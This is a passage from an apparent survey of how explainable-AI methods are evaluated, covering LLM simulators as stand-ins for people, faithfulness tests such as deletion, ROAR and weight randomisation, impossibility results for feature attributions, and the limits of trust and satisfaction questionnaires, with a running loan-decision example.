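A language model used as a simulator can predict some of a classifier's errors without any information about the classifier, because it makes some of the same mistakes. A biography of a surgeon who operates on jaws, for example, might lead both models to answer "dentist". Testing on equal numbers of the classifier's successes and errors cancels out the simulator's knowledge of the task only if the simulator is equally accurate on both, which it isn't when both models find the same cases hard. Suppose there are two classes,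 and the simulator gives the true label for 95% of the cases the classifier gets right but only 55% of those it gets wrong. The simulator then matches the classifier's answer on 95% of the successes and 45% of the errors, for a score of 0.7.

A score of 0.7 alone is therefore not evidence that a simulator has learned anything about the model. But the result doesn't show that simulators ignore explanations or that the explanations are useless. The team suspects that simulators mostly solve the task themselves and that explanations change their answers only slightly, but accepts that the explanations may instead have contained little useful information.

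Several other results in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* fit the team's suspicion. On one set of film reviews, simulators without examples or explanations matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time, but matched the classifier only about half the time. In a test with three medical occupations, two methods had the same average score, although one described dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while the other only listed words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the class. Telling the simulator to imitate a classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most when the task was difficult, such as telling anger from annoyance.

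The explanations could still be weak. A check like the one in ALMANACS, using an explanation known to predict the classifier's errors, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

### Explanations that reveal the hidden names

The 2026 team showed that hiding the class names, as ConSim did, creates a different shortcut, even though it should force a simulator to rely on the explanations. They wrote a deliberately uninformative explanation in which the only concept for each class is the class's name. If the classifier predicts "surgeon", the explanation is "surgeon". Nobody could learn from this how the classifier distinguishes surgeons from dentists, or when it confuses them.

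With the class names visible, the empty explanation changed the average score by only 0.2 percentage points. With the names hidden, it beat every real method, scoring 2.2 points more than the best of them and 13.8 points more than no explanation. The empty explanation pairs labels such as "Class_0" with occupations such as "surgeon", so the simulator can infer the occupation from each new biography on its own and answer with the matching label.

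This is a form of label leakage. In tests with people, the usual worry is that an explanation reveals the output for the case they have to predict. Here the explanation reveals what the hidden labels mean, so leakage can occur even though the simulator never sees explanations of the test cases.

Real explanations can leak in the same way. "Dentistry" and "teeth" identify a hidden class almost as well as "dentist" does, so deleting the class names from explanations would not solve the problem. This casts doubt on ConSim's ranking, because explanations had given a clear benefit only when the class names were hidden. A method could rank highly because its words make the classes easy to guess. But the classifier may also rely on those words, so a high score doesn't show that an explanation is bad.

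*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* ends with recommendations for anyone who runs such a test:

- Include more of the model's errors than ordinary use would produce.
- Add an empty explanation that leaks the labels, to check whether the ranking rewards leakage.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable results, and report the size of any gain as well as its statistical significance.
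- Choose new or difficult tasks that simulators can't easily solve from what they already know.

The team's simulators had at most 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and did not reason before answering. Much larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the tasks directly, so it isn't clear which way the results would change.

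### Testing agents that explain models

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around a task that general knowledge is not enough to solve. It tests LLM agents that answer users' questions about a model by running explanation tools, such as SHAP, and writing up the results. The models they explain play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The three players were trained with different goals: one looks for diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. Someone who knows the game but not the player's goal will often predict the wrong move.

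The benchmark still relies on simulated prediction. A second LLM, the evaluator, reads the agent's explanation and derives five predictions from it. For example, if the explanation says that the player is making a pickaxe to get iron, the evaluator might predict a different action if the iron is removed. The software makes that change in the game, runs the player and records what it does. The score is the share of predictions that come true, and the evaluator does not mark them itself.

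Kim and colleagues' agent checks uncertain claims against the player before it answers. It scored 0.46 over 41 scenarios, while the best rival method scored 0.20. Without this check, the agent scored 0.17, although its explanations scored 0.99 for fluency.

The researchers call the score "faithfulness", but 0.46 means that 46% of the predictions this evaluator drew from the explanations came true, not that 46% of the statements in an explanation are true. The evaluator also draws different predictions from each explanation, so one that makes a few simple claims may get an easier test than one that describes a whole strategy. The score depends on the evaluator too. It was 0.40 when the same evaluator drew new predictions from the same explanations, and 0.28 with a smaller evaluator. The checking agent scored highest each time, so the score is more useful for comparing methods than for grading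 any one of them. The researchers did not test whether people could make better predictions after reading the explanations.

Kim and colleagues also ran the agents on three familiar datasets, about diabetes, reoffending and credit, and found the same shortcut as the ConSim replication. An LLM that used no explanation tools scored 0.74, slightly above the checking agent's 0.70. A random explanation would score about 0.5. The researchers then retrained each model without its most important input, such as the number of previous crimes. The LLM's average score fell because it still relied on what such models usually do, while the checking agent's score stayed about the same.

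### What a simulator's success says about people

If an explanation improves an LLM simulator's predictions, it contains information that the LLM can use, but people may not be able to use it. In ALMANACS, GPT-4 predicted the artificial model best when it had the exact weights, but many people would find the rough description easier to apply. An LLM can also consult every example and explanation in its prompt as it answers, whereas some of Hase and Bansal's students struggled to remember what they had seen.

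An explanation that doesn't help a simulator may still help people. Mills and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-4 and to their ten human participants. GPT-4 predicted better than the participants on almost every topic, but on the hiring questions, two kinds of explanation helped the participants and not GPT-4. Overall, no explanation clearly improved on the baseline for either. Mills and colleagues count this as support for using simulators, but the support is weak, because even when a set of explanations helps neither people nor an LLM, the best one for people may not be the best one for the LLM.

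*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a published experiment with seven LLMs in place of the participants. The original experiment compared two kinds of explanation for an app's decisions, such as whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. The two best LLMs reproduced six of its nine statistical conclusions. LLMs matched people best when predicting the app's output and worst when rating their own confidence. This was only one experiment, and the original may have been in the LLMs' training data. Poché and colleagues cite the LLM study in support of ConSim, but concede that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking.

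Simulators can still narrow the options before a study with people. In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth used an LLM to compare ways of presenting feature attributions in words. Showing the LLM the most influential sentence from the input improved its predictions, while showing it lists of influential words had no effect or made them worse. Rewriting the evidence as fluent prose brought very small gains. A developer with money for one human experiment could reasonably use it to test the influential sentences.

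To find out whether an LLM can replace people, researchers would have to give both the same test, with the same learning examples, explanations and new inputs. The people should belong to the model's intended audience, and the task should be new to the LLM. Researchers should compare how much each explanation improves predictions, since people and the LLM could have the same raw accuracy for different reasons. They would also need many explanations of varying quality, including an empty one, to see whether those that help the LLM most also help people most.

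The lender, for instance, could test ten versions of its rejection letter on applicants and on an LLM. If the two sets of gains matched closely, it could use the LLM to screen further versions. It would have to repeat the comparison before relying on a different LLM, or before using the results to decide what to tell a regulator.

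## Does the explanation match what the model computes?

An explanation can help people predict a model's decisions and still be wrong about how the model works. Suppose the lender's neural network rejects people because of their postcode, but the lender's letters give low income as the reason. If poorer applicants tend to live in the postcodes the network gives lower scores, anyone who believes the letters will predict most decisions correctly. Prediction tests can miss this kind of error, so researchers also compare explanations with the model's computations.

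### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should test whether an explanation is faithful to the model's computation separately from whether it is plausible to people, because it can be one without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce reasons that sound convincing, but nothing in its training ties them to the computation behind a decision. Such an explanation may be worse than an obviously bad one if a judge takes it to be the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

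Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Helping users make better decisions is not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

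A black box is explainable only if someone can give an accurate, or faithful, explanation of it. If none of the lender's post-hoc explanations of its neural network is faithful, the lender has no basis for calling the network explainable, however clear its letters are. Jacovi and Goldberg would also test models that developers call inherently interpretable. Some language models, for instance, calculate "attention" weights for the words they read. Researchers treated these weights as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

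### Deleting the inputs ranked highest

The most common check is a deletion test, which works like this:

1. Rank the inputs by the importance the explanation gives them.
2. Replace the top input with a neutral value, run the model again and record how much the output changes.
3. Replace the next input as well, and so on down the ranking.
4. Average the changes. A larger average counts as better, because deleting important inputs should affect the output quickly.

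The loan regression is small enough to test by hand. The rejected applicant scored 18. Suppose explanation A ranks her missed payment first, then her debt, income and time in the job, while explanation B swaps the first two. The table shows how replacing each input alone changes her score, using replacement values from three sources. The applicant who just qualifies earns £30,000, spends 32% of it on repayments, has missed no payments and has held her job for one year, which gives her a score of exactly 30.

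| Replacement values | Missed payment | Debt | Income | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average past applicant | +6 | +5 | +4 | +4 |
| Zero | +12 | +20 | −24 | −6 |
| Applicant who just qualifies | +12 | +4 | 0 | −4 |

When average values replace the deleted inputs, deleting A's top input raises the score by 6 and deleting B's raises it by 5, so A does better. When zeros replace them, B does better, by 20 to 12. The order still reverses when the results are averaged over all four steps of the ranking. A scores 12.75 to B's 12.5 with average values, and 13.5 to B's 15.5 with zeros.

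The test result, like the attributions, depends on whom the applicant is compared with, so the choice of replacement values needs a reason. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) favour a comparison with someone close to the approval threshold for the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, because a notice should show where the application fell short. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that allows this choice, but their illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

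Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. A weighted sum can handle an applicant who has no income but has held a job for three years, while a neural network may respond erratically. A large change in the network's output might then reflect how unusual the case is rather than how important the deleted input was. Text and images also have no obvious neutral value to substitute for deleted content. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) studied models that read documents using words, layout and images together. They chose replacement values by trying different combinations on random parts of the input and measuring how well the models still performed.

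### Retraining after deletion

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tries to solve the problem of inputs unlike the training data by retraining. Its test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the pixels ranked most important with an average colour in every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. This training includes the blank patches, so if the new network does badly, the deleted pixels probably carried useful information.

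A network that recognised 76.68% of ordinary test images recognised only 0.5% after 90% of the pixels were blanked out at random. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so lost information accounts for only about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost.

Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Three popular kinds of heatmap, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random ranking of pixels. The plain gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Integrated Gradients adds up such responses along a path from a blank image to the real one. Two methods that combine many noisy heatmaps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

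ROAR's weakness is that it tests a different model from the one the explanation describes. Suppose the lender's data include annual income and monthly salary, and its network uses only annual income. A faithful explanation ranks annual income first. After that column is deleted, a new network can learn to predict just as well from monthly salary, so the test counts against a correct explanation. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem with redundant inputs and recommended deleting different amounts of the input to detect it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later reported a persistent bias related to how blurry the heatmaps are.

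### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple check. They made a heatmap for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made the heatmap again. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so if the heatmap stays the same, it can't have depended on that learning.

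Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but can't learn a general rule from, and compared their heatmaps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

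Looking at the heatmaps was a poor way to judge the results. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had lost their learned weights. But when the researchers compared the old and new pixel scores, counting whether each was positive or negative, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they began removing the learned weights.

A method may fail the test partly because of the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, highlighting the relevant object for a trained network but not for one with random weights. Passing proves little by itself, because a method that used the weights only to generate a random pattern would also produce a new heatmap whenever the weights changed.

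### Comparing with a known answer

Researchers can also find faults in explanations, and in the tests of those explanations, by creating data in which they know which inputs matter. Hooker and colleagues generated cases with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the 12 useless ones first. When they deleted inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy soon fell, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

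Even when researchers know which inputs are informative, they may not know which ones a trained model uses. For example, a network might classify photographs of boats accurately by recognising water. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the water, but a researcher who had marked the boats as the right answer would wrongly judge the heatmap unfaithful. Researchers who write the model by hand know which inputs it uses, but an explanation method that works on a simple model may not work on a large network.

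### Whether the measures agree

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small case in which three established measures each prefer a different explanation. The model has four inputs that can be on or off, and its score is 20 when all are on. The measures are:

- *Infidelity*, the average squared gap between the effect an explanation assigns to a change and the actual effect. In this case, each change switches off one input. Lower is better.
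- *Sufficiency*, the score lost when only the two top-ranked inputs stay on. Lower is better.
- *Comprehensiveness*, the score lost when the two top-ranked inputs are switched off. Higher is better.

| Inputs ranked highest | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The measures give conflicting results because the inputs work in combination. Switching off only input 1 lowers the score by 12 points, more than switching off any other single input, but inputs 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1. All three results are correct. Infidelity checks predictions about single changes, sufficiency checks whether the named inputs are enough, and comprehensiveness checks whether the model needs them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness test is incomplete until someone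 specifies what the reader is supposed to learn from the explanation.

They show the practical consequence with another credit example. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure, which uses a method related to SHAP, splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, 2 each, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either one of the first two factors would lower the score by 4. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

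Tests on real models have found only partial agreement among faithfulness measures. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, who concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". In October 2026, Saifullah and colleagues applied 17 measures of faithfulness and other qualities to 13 explanation methods on eight document datasets. Several of the faithfulness measures agreed moderately or strongly, but they judged two others, Monotonicity and a version of Infidelity, unreliable.

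*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduced a measure that turns explanations into a predictor and tests that predictor on new cases. The study ranked four explanation methods in 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. The new measure's rankings correlated with those of an established measure, faithfulness correlation, at 0.45 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A developer could easily choose a different method depending on which measure she used.

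According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), deletion tests on language models can be unfair when one method's scores lead the test to remove more text than another's. The paper adjusts for the amount of information lost. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. Even if the measures agree, they have no pass mark. In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) found no threshold for acceptable faithfulness in 15 surveys.

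### What common attributions cannot reveal

For some questions, better measurement would not help, because the explanation doesn't contain the answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients share. These methods are *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output for a baseline:

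φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here φ₁ to φₚ are the attributions, f(x) is the output for the case, and E[f(X)] is the average output for the baseline. For example, the applicant's four attributions add up to −19, the gap between her score and the average applicant's. The methods are also *linear*. If a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own contribution.

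Suppose the lender considers two new models that differ only in how they score income. In both, an income of £30,000 contributes 24 points and one of £35,000 contributes 28. The applicant earns £30,000, so both models give her income an attribution of −4 relative to an income of £35,000. But an income of £31,000 contributes 24.8 points in the first model and 23 in the second. An extra £1,000 would therefore raise her score under the first model and lower it under the second, and she can't tell from the −4 which model the lender is using.

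Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two ways a model might behave near a case. Imagine a user who looks at an attribution and decides whether the model has behaviour 0 or behaviour 1. *Specificity* is her chance of being right when the truth is 0, and *sensitivity* is her chance when it is 1, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

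Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution cannot guarantee anything better than guessing. The result holds under these conditions:

- The method is complete and linear, and the user relies on its output alone.
- The input can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes values outside the range she is asking about.
- The possible models are flexible enough to behave in almost any way outside that range. Neural networks of moderate size usually are, but linear models are not.

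The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the loan regression, and attributions for it can be reliable. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions fail for every trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tables of data and three sets of images, then tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on images.

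The researchers suggest running the model again with changed inputs instead. In one of their examples, which has ten inputs and a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where the model is sensitive, with no false alarms. The applicant's question is much easier to answer, because the lender only has to enter £31,000 and see whether her score rises.

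The −4 is still faithful. It correctly measures how much of the gap between the two people is due to income, but it does not measure the effect of a small raise.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, partly with computer-checked proofs, on ranking strongly correlated inputs by importance. Two equally good models may rely on different inputs in a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model can change when the developer retrains. Averaging over many models stabilizes the ranking only by leaving the correlated inputs tied.

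### Correct explanations that people still misunderstand

Most researchers who study faithfulness assume that more faithful explanations produce better understanding. Baer and colleagues tested this by controlling how correct the explanations were. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them jagged curves, each with a heatmap marking the part that supposedly determined an AI's decision. A peak in that part meant class A and a valley meant class B. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to know where to look.

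The researchers assigned the labels using the rule, not a trained model, and presented them as an AI's decisions, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. They made the explanation less correct by shifting the heatmap sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the part of the curve that mattered. Each participant saw one level of correctness, practised on 20 curves with feedback, and then predicted the AI's decisions for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of .50. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

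| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones, so correctness does matter. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was .066 lower at 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of .148 to a gain of .017. A test for any loss narrowly missed significance (p = .059), and a second test could not rule out a loss of .10 or more, which means two extra errors in 20 predictions (p = .206). The data are therefore compatible with both no harm and substantial harm, and they don't show that 85% is good enough. Baer and colleagues point out that real explanation methods could plausibly differ in correctness by this much.

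Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 named the right pattern, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. As with the fox photographs in Colin and colleagues' study, the heatmap showed where to look but not what to look for. Some participants may have understood the rule without being able to put it into words, so 14 of 51 could be an underestimate.

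The experiment used one simple rule and one kind of explanation. Its measure of correctness, overlap with a known answer, may not match the deletion scores most papers report. Every group saw heatmaps, so the study can't show whether the poor ones misled people or gave them nothing useful. Still, most people who saw the fully correct heatmaps could not say what the AI was doing, even though those heatmaps were as accurate as the format allowed.

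A high faithfulness score is evidence that an explanation matches the model in one specified respect, for the cases and replacement values tested. For the model to be explainable, someone must also be able to understand and use the explanation.

An explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no simplified explanation will match a complex model everywhere, and they want researchers to establish when one is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. For example, the lender might show that its explanations predict the effect of paying off a debt to within two points for 95% of applicants.

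## Do trust and satisfaction show that a model is explainable?

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to show it to people and ask what they think. Many researchers treat high ratings as evidence that the explanation works. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people, most of them with medical training, evaluated explanations of a working AI system. About 30 studies measured trust and 11 measured satisfaction. More studies measured understanding than anything else, but 17 of those 33 only asked participants how well they understood. Only two used a questionnaire to find out what participants believed about the model.

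The reviewers list the questions that the studies asked, including these:

- *Trust:* "What is your trust level in this AI model?"
- *Satisfaction:* "Does it look good?"
- *Understanding:* "I understand what the system is thinking."

A doctor can mistakenly agree with the last statement, and the study's results would not reveal the mistake. Some questions are also hard to answer accurately. Participants in one study had to say whether they trusted the system "as it provides interpretations of the results", which leaves no good answer for someone who trusts it because of its track record. Most of the studies used their own questions and almost none reused another study's, so their scores are hard to compare.

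Ratings also depend on things other than the explanation. One study in the review found that people who are generally easy to satisfy were more satisfied with the explanations. Another found that people were more satisfied when the model was more accurate.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

The best-known questionnaire of this kind comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Robert Hoffman and three colleagues. People rate their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. In the wording that *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reprints, a person who agrees with all eight believes that the explanations:

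- enable her to understand how the model works
- are satisfactory
- are detailed enough
- appear complete
- tell her how to use the model
- are useful for her goals
- show how accurate the model is
- let her judge when to trust the model and when not to.

Only the first statement is directly about understanding how the model works, and it records the person's impression. Suppose, as before, that a lender's network rejects people because of their postcode, but the lender's letters give low income as the reason. An applicant could agree with most of the eight statements, and so give a false explanation a high score, because the letter is clear, looks complete and seems to tell her what to do.

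Hoffman's team tested the scale in two ways. One was to calculate Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's answers to the statements become more consistent. The scale scored 0.86, which is high for such a short questionnaire, and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reported a lower but adequate 0.746. Consistent answers suggest that the statements measure something in common, but that could be whether people like the explanation.

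The other test checked whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. It had eight participants, all students or junior researchers at one institute, which is too few to establish much. Separating explanations that researchers have already labelled good and bad is also easier than detecting whether someone has understood a model.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, who developed the satisfaction scale, treat satisfaction as distinct from understanding. Their paper *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) lists it alongside separate measures of people's mental models, their trust and their performance with the AI. Other researchers sometimes miss this distinction. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used seven statements almost identical to those in the satisfaction scale but called them an "Explainability Scale". The new name suggests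 that a high score describes the model, but the score still measures how satisfied people were.

### Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

Trust is harder to define than satisfaction. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, tie it to a *contract*, which is something specific that people expect an AI to do. One of them restates the definitions in a later paper, Miller (2022), *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*:

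- A person *trusts* an AI to uphold a contract in a given context if she believes that it will and accepts the risk that it won't.
- An AI is *trustworthy* with respect to a contract if it is capable of upholding it.
- Trust is *warranted* if the AI's trustworthiness is what causes it.

Suppose a loan officer expects that at least nine in ten of the borrowers her employer's network approves will repay. She trusts the network to achieve this if she lets it decide applications and accepts the possible losses. The network is trustworthy in this respect if it can meet that standard. It may still be untrustworthy under another contract, such as not penalising people for their postcode. If a questionnaire asks only whether she trusts the AI, nobody can tell which contract she has in mind.

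Her trust is warranted if it comes from checking the network's decisions on 500 past loans, but not if it comes from the vendor's brochure, even if the network is good. As *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes, trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

Warranted trust doesn't require an explanation either. Jacovi and colleagues say it can come from the AI's reasoning or from its observed behaviour. The officer who checked 500 loans relied on behaviour alone. She has good grounds for her trust, even though she may have no idea how the network works.

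Miller complains that researchers often confuse trust with trustworthiness. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, for example, describes a questionnaire about users' trust as an assessment of trustworthiness. Users' answers can show whether they trust a system, but researchers must test the system itself to find out whether it deserves that trust.

### When a good explanation should lower trust

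People can understand a model without trusting it, and trust it without understanding it. All four combinations occur:

| | Trusted | Not trusted |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood** | A loan officer can work through the four-input formula and has seen it perform well. | Analysts find out how a credit model works and discover that it relies too heavily on one input. |
| **Not understood** | A bank relies on a neural network to detect fraud because it has performed well for years. | A loan officer refuses to use a new network that she can't follow and that has no track record. |

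The credit model and the fraud detector are examples from Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained a model made of many decision trees on a public dataset of credit-card customers to predict who would default. Feature attributions showed that one input, the customer's most recent repayment status, dominated the predictions. Recent behaviour could deserve a large weight, so they also examined the model's errors. The model often wrongly predicted that customers who had recently paid late would default, and that customers who were up to date would not. Hall and colleagues concluded that the model was "explainable, but likely untrustworthy".

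In a case like this, a good explanation should lower trust. A researcher who judged explanations by how much they raised trust would count this one as a failure and prefer one that hid the problem. Hall and colleagues recommend using explanations to increase understanding, and tests for errors and discrimination to decide whether to trust a model.

Miller's remedy is to vary how trustworthy the model is. Researchers can make a worse version by adding random noise, then check whether an explanation raises trust in the good version and lowers it in the bad one. Suppose people rate their trust in two versions of the lender's network from 1 to 7, with these invented results:

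| | Trust in the accurate network | Trust in the faulty network |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Explanation A | 6 | 6 |
| Explanation B | 5 | 2 |

A researcher who tested only the accurate network would choose explanation A, even though A makes people trust both networks equally and B helps them tell the two apart. Miller also wants participants to have something to lose if they trust the wrong model, and recommends observing whether they rely on a model, because what people say about their trust may not match what they do.

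### Explanations that explain nothing

In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues found that people often granted a small favour when the reason given for it contained no information, such as needing to use a photocopier "to make copies". They called such reasons placebic, after the placebo. A placebic explanation of a loan decision might read, "Our model considered all the details of your application and found that you did not qualify."

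Placebic explanations are a good control, like dummy pills in a drug trial. If people rate them as highly as real explanations, the ratings don't measure what the explanations convey. In a small 2019 study of a nutrition app, Eiband and colleagues found that placebic explanations raised users' trust about as much as real ones. Two larger studies from late 2025 tested satisfaction and had more complicated results.

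The first study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), used an AI assistant to teach chess tactics to online workers. Participants attempted up to ten practice puzzles, and the assistant recommended a move when they made a mistake. One group received no explanations. Another received placebic explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third received "actionable" explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then attempted up to five test puzzles without help and rated the experience on a seven-point scale. Solving a puzzle in fewer moves and less time earned a higher score.

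The second study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), by the same three researchers, asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to claim their state pensions, based on factors such as lifespan and marital status. A placebic explanation might say only that claiming at 70 brings this person the largest benefits in the long run. The actionable version added that people with long lives should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Each group of 63 participants completed ten practice cases, then ten test cases without explanations.

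| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: average test score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pensions: average test error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both studies, people performed significantly better after actionable explanations than after placebic ones (p = 0.024 for chess and 0.0025 for pensions). The advantage of actionable explanations over no explanation was not significant for chess. For pensions, it was significant in the bonuses people earned for accuracy (p = 0.036) but not in their errors (p = 0.073).

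The ratings did not show the same pattern. In the chess study, 96 people rated their satisfaction with the practice and with the assistant, and how much the explanations had helped. None of the three ratings differed significantly between the groups. In the pension study, people were about equally satisfied with the assistant whether its explanations were placebic or actionable. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, but a further test narrowly ruled out a gap of half a point on the seven-point scale (p = 0.048). For how helpful people found the explanations, the study found neither a significant difference nor equivalence.

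In both studies, people who saw placebic (empty) explanations were not significantly more satisfied than people who saw none, so neither study shows that such explanations raise satisfaction. Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to, and the abstract of the chess paper still states that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of quality. The researchers suggest that the chess explanations may have been annoying, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The two studies do support the claim that satisfaction can fail to reflect a difference in quality that a performance test detects.

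The chess scores leave out 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because people did not finish them, took over five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. Many of the worst failures are therefore missing. In both studies, the AI's answer was also the right answer, so a good score shows that someone learned about chess or pensions, but not necessarily about the AI.

In the pension study, people who made smaller errors tended to be more satisfied with the practice and to find the explanations more helpful, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.32. But participants saw their error after each test answer and completed the survey last, so they may have been rating how well they had just done. Using their understanding can also change how people rate it. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which participants rated their understanding lower after taking a test.

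In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues found that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they made decisions with an AI's help. Tests of how well people could predict what the AI would decide did not predict this either, so a simulation test is not necessarily a better guide to decisions than a questionnaire.

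### Fluent text and confidence

Language models can turn a list of feature attributions into fluent prose that is rated highly for clarity and plausibility. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether such prose also helps its readers. The readers in all five experiments were language models, not people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of a model that forecast one household's weekly electricity use, then made 2,730 judgments about its forecasts.

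One experiment controlled for the mere presence of text. Readers estimated the size of a forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the inputs, the attributions and the forecasting model's usual accuracy. Some also saw an explanation written for that week's forecast, while others saw one written for a different week.

| Text shown | Accuracy | Average confidence |
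|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this week's forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

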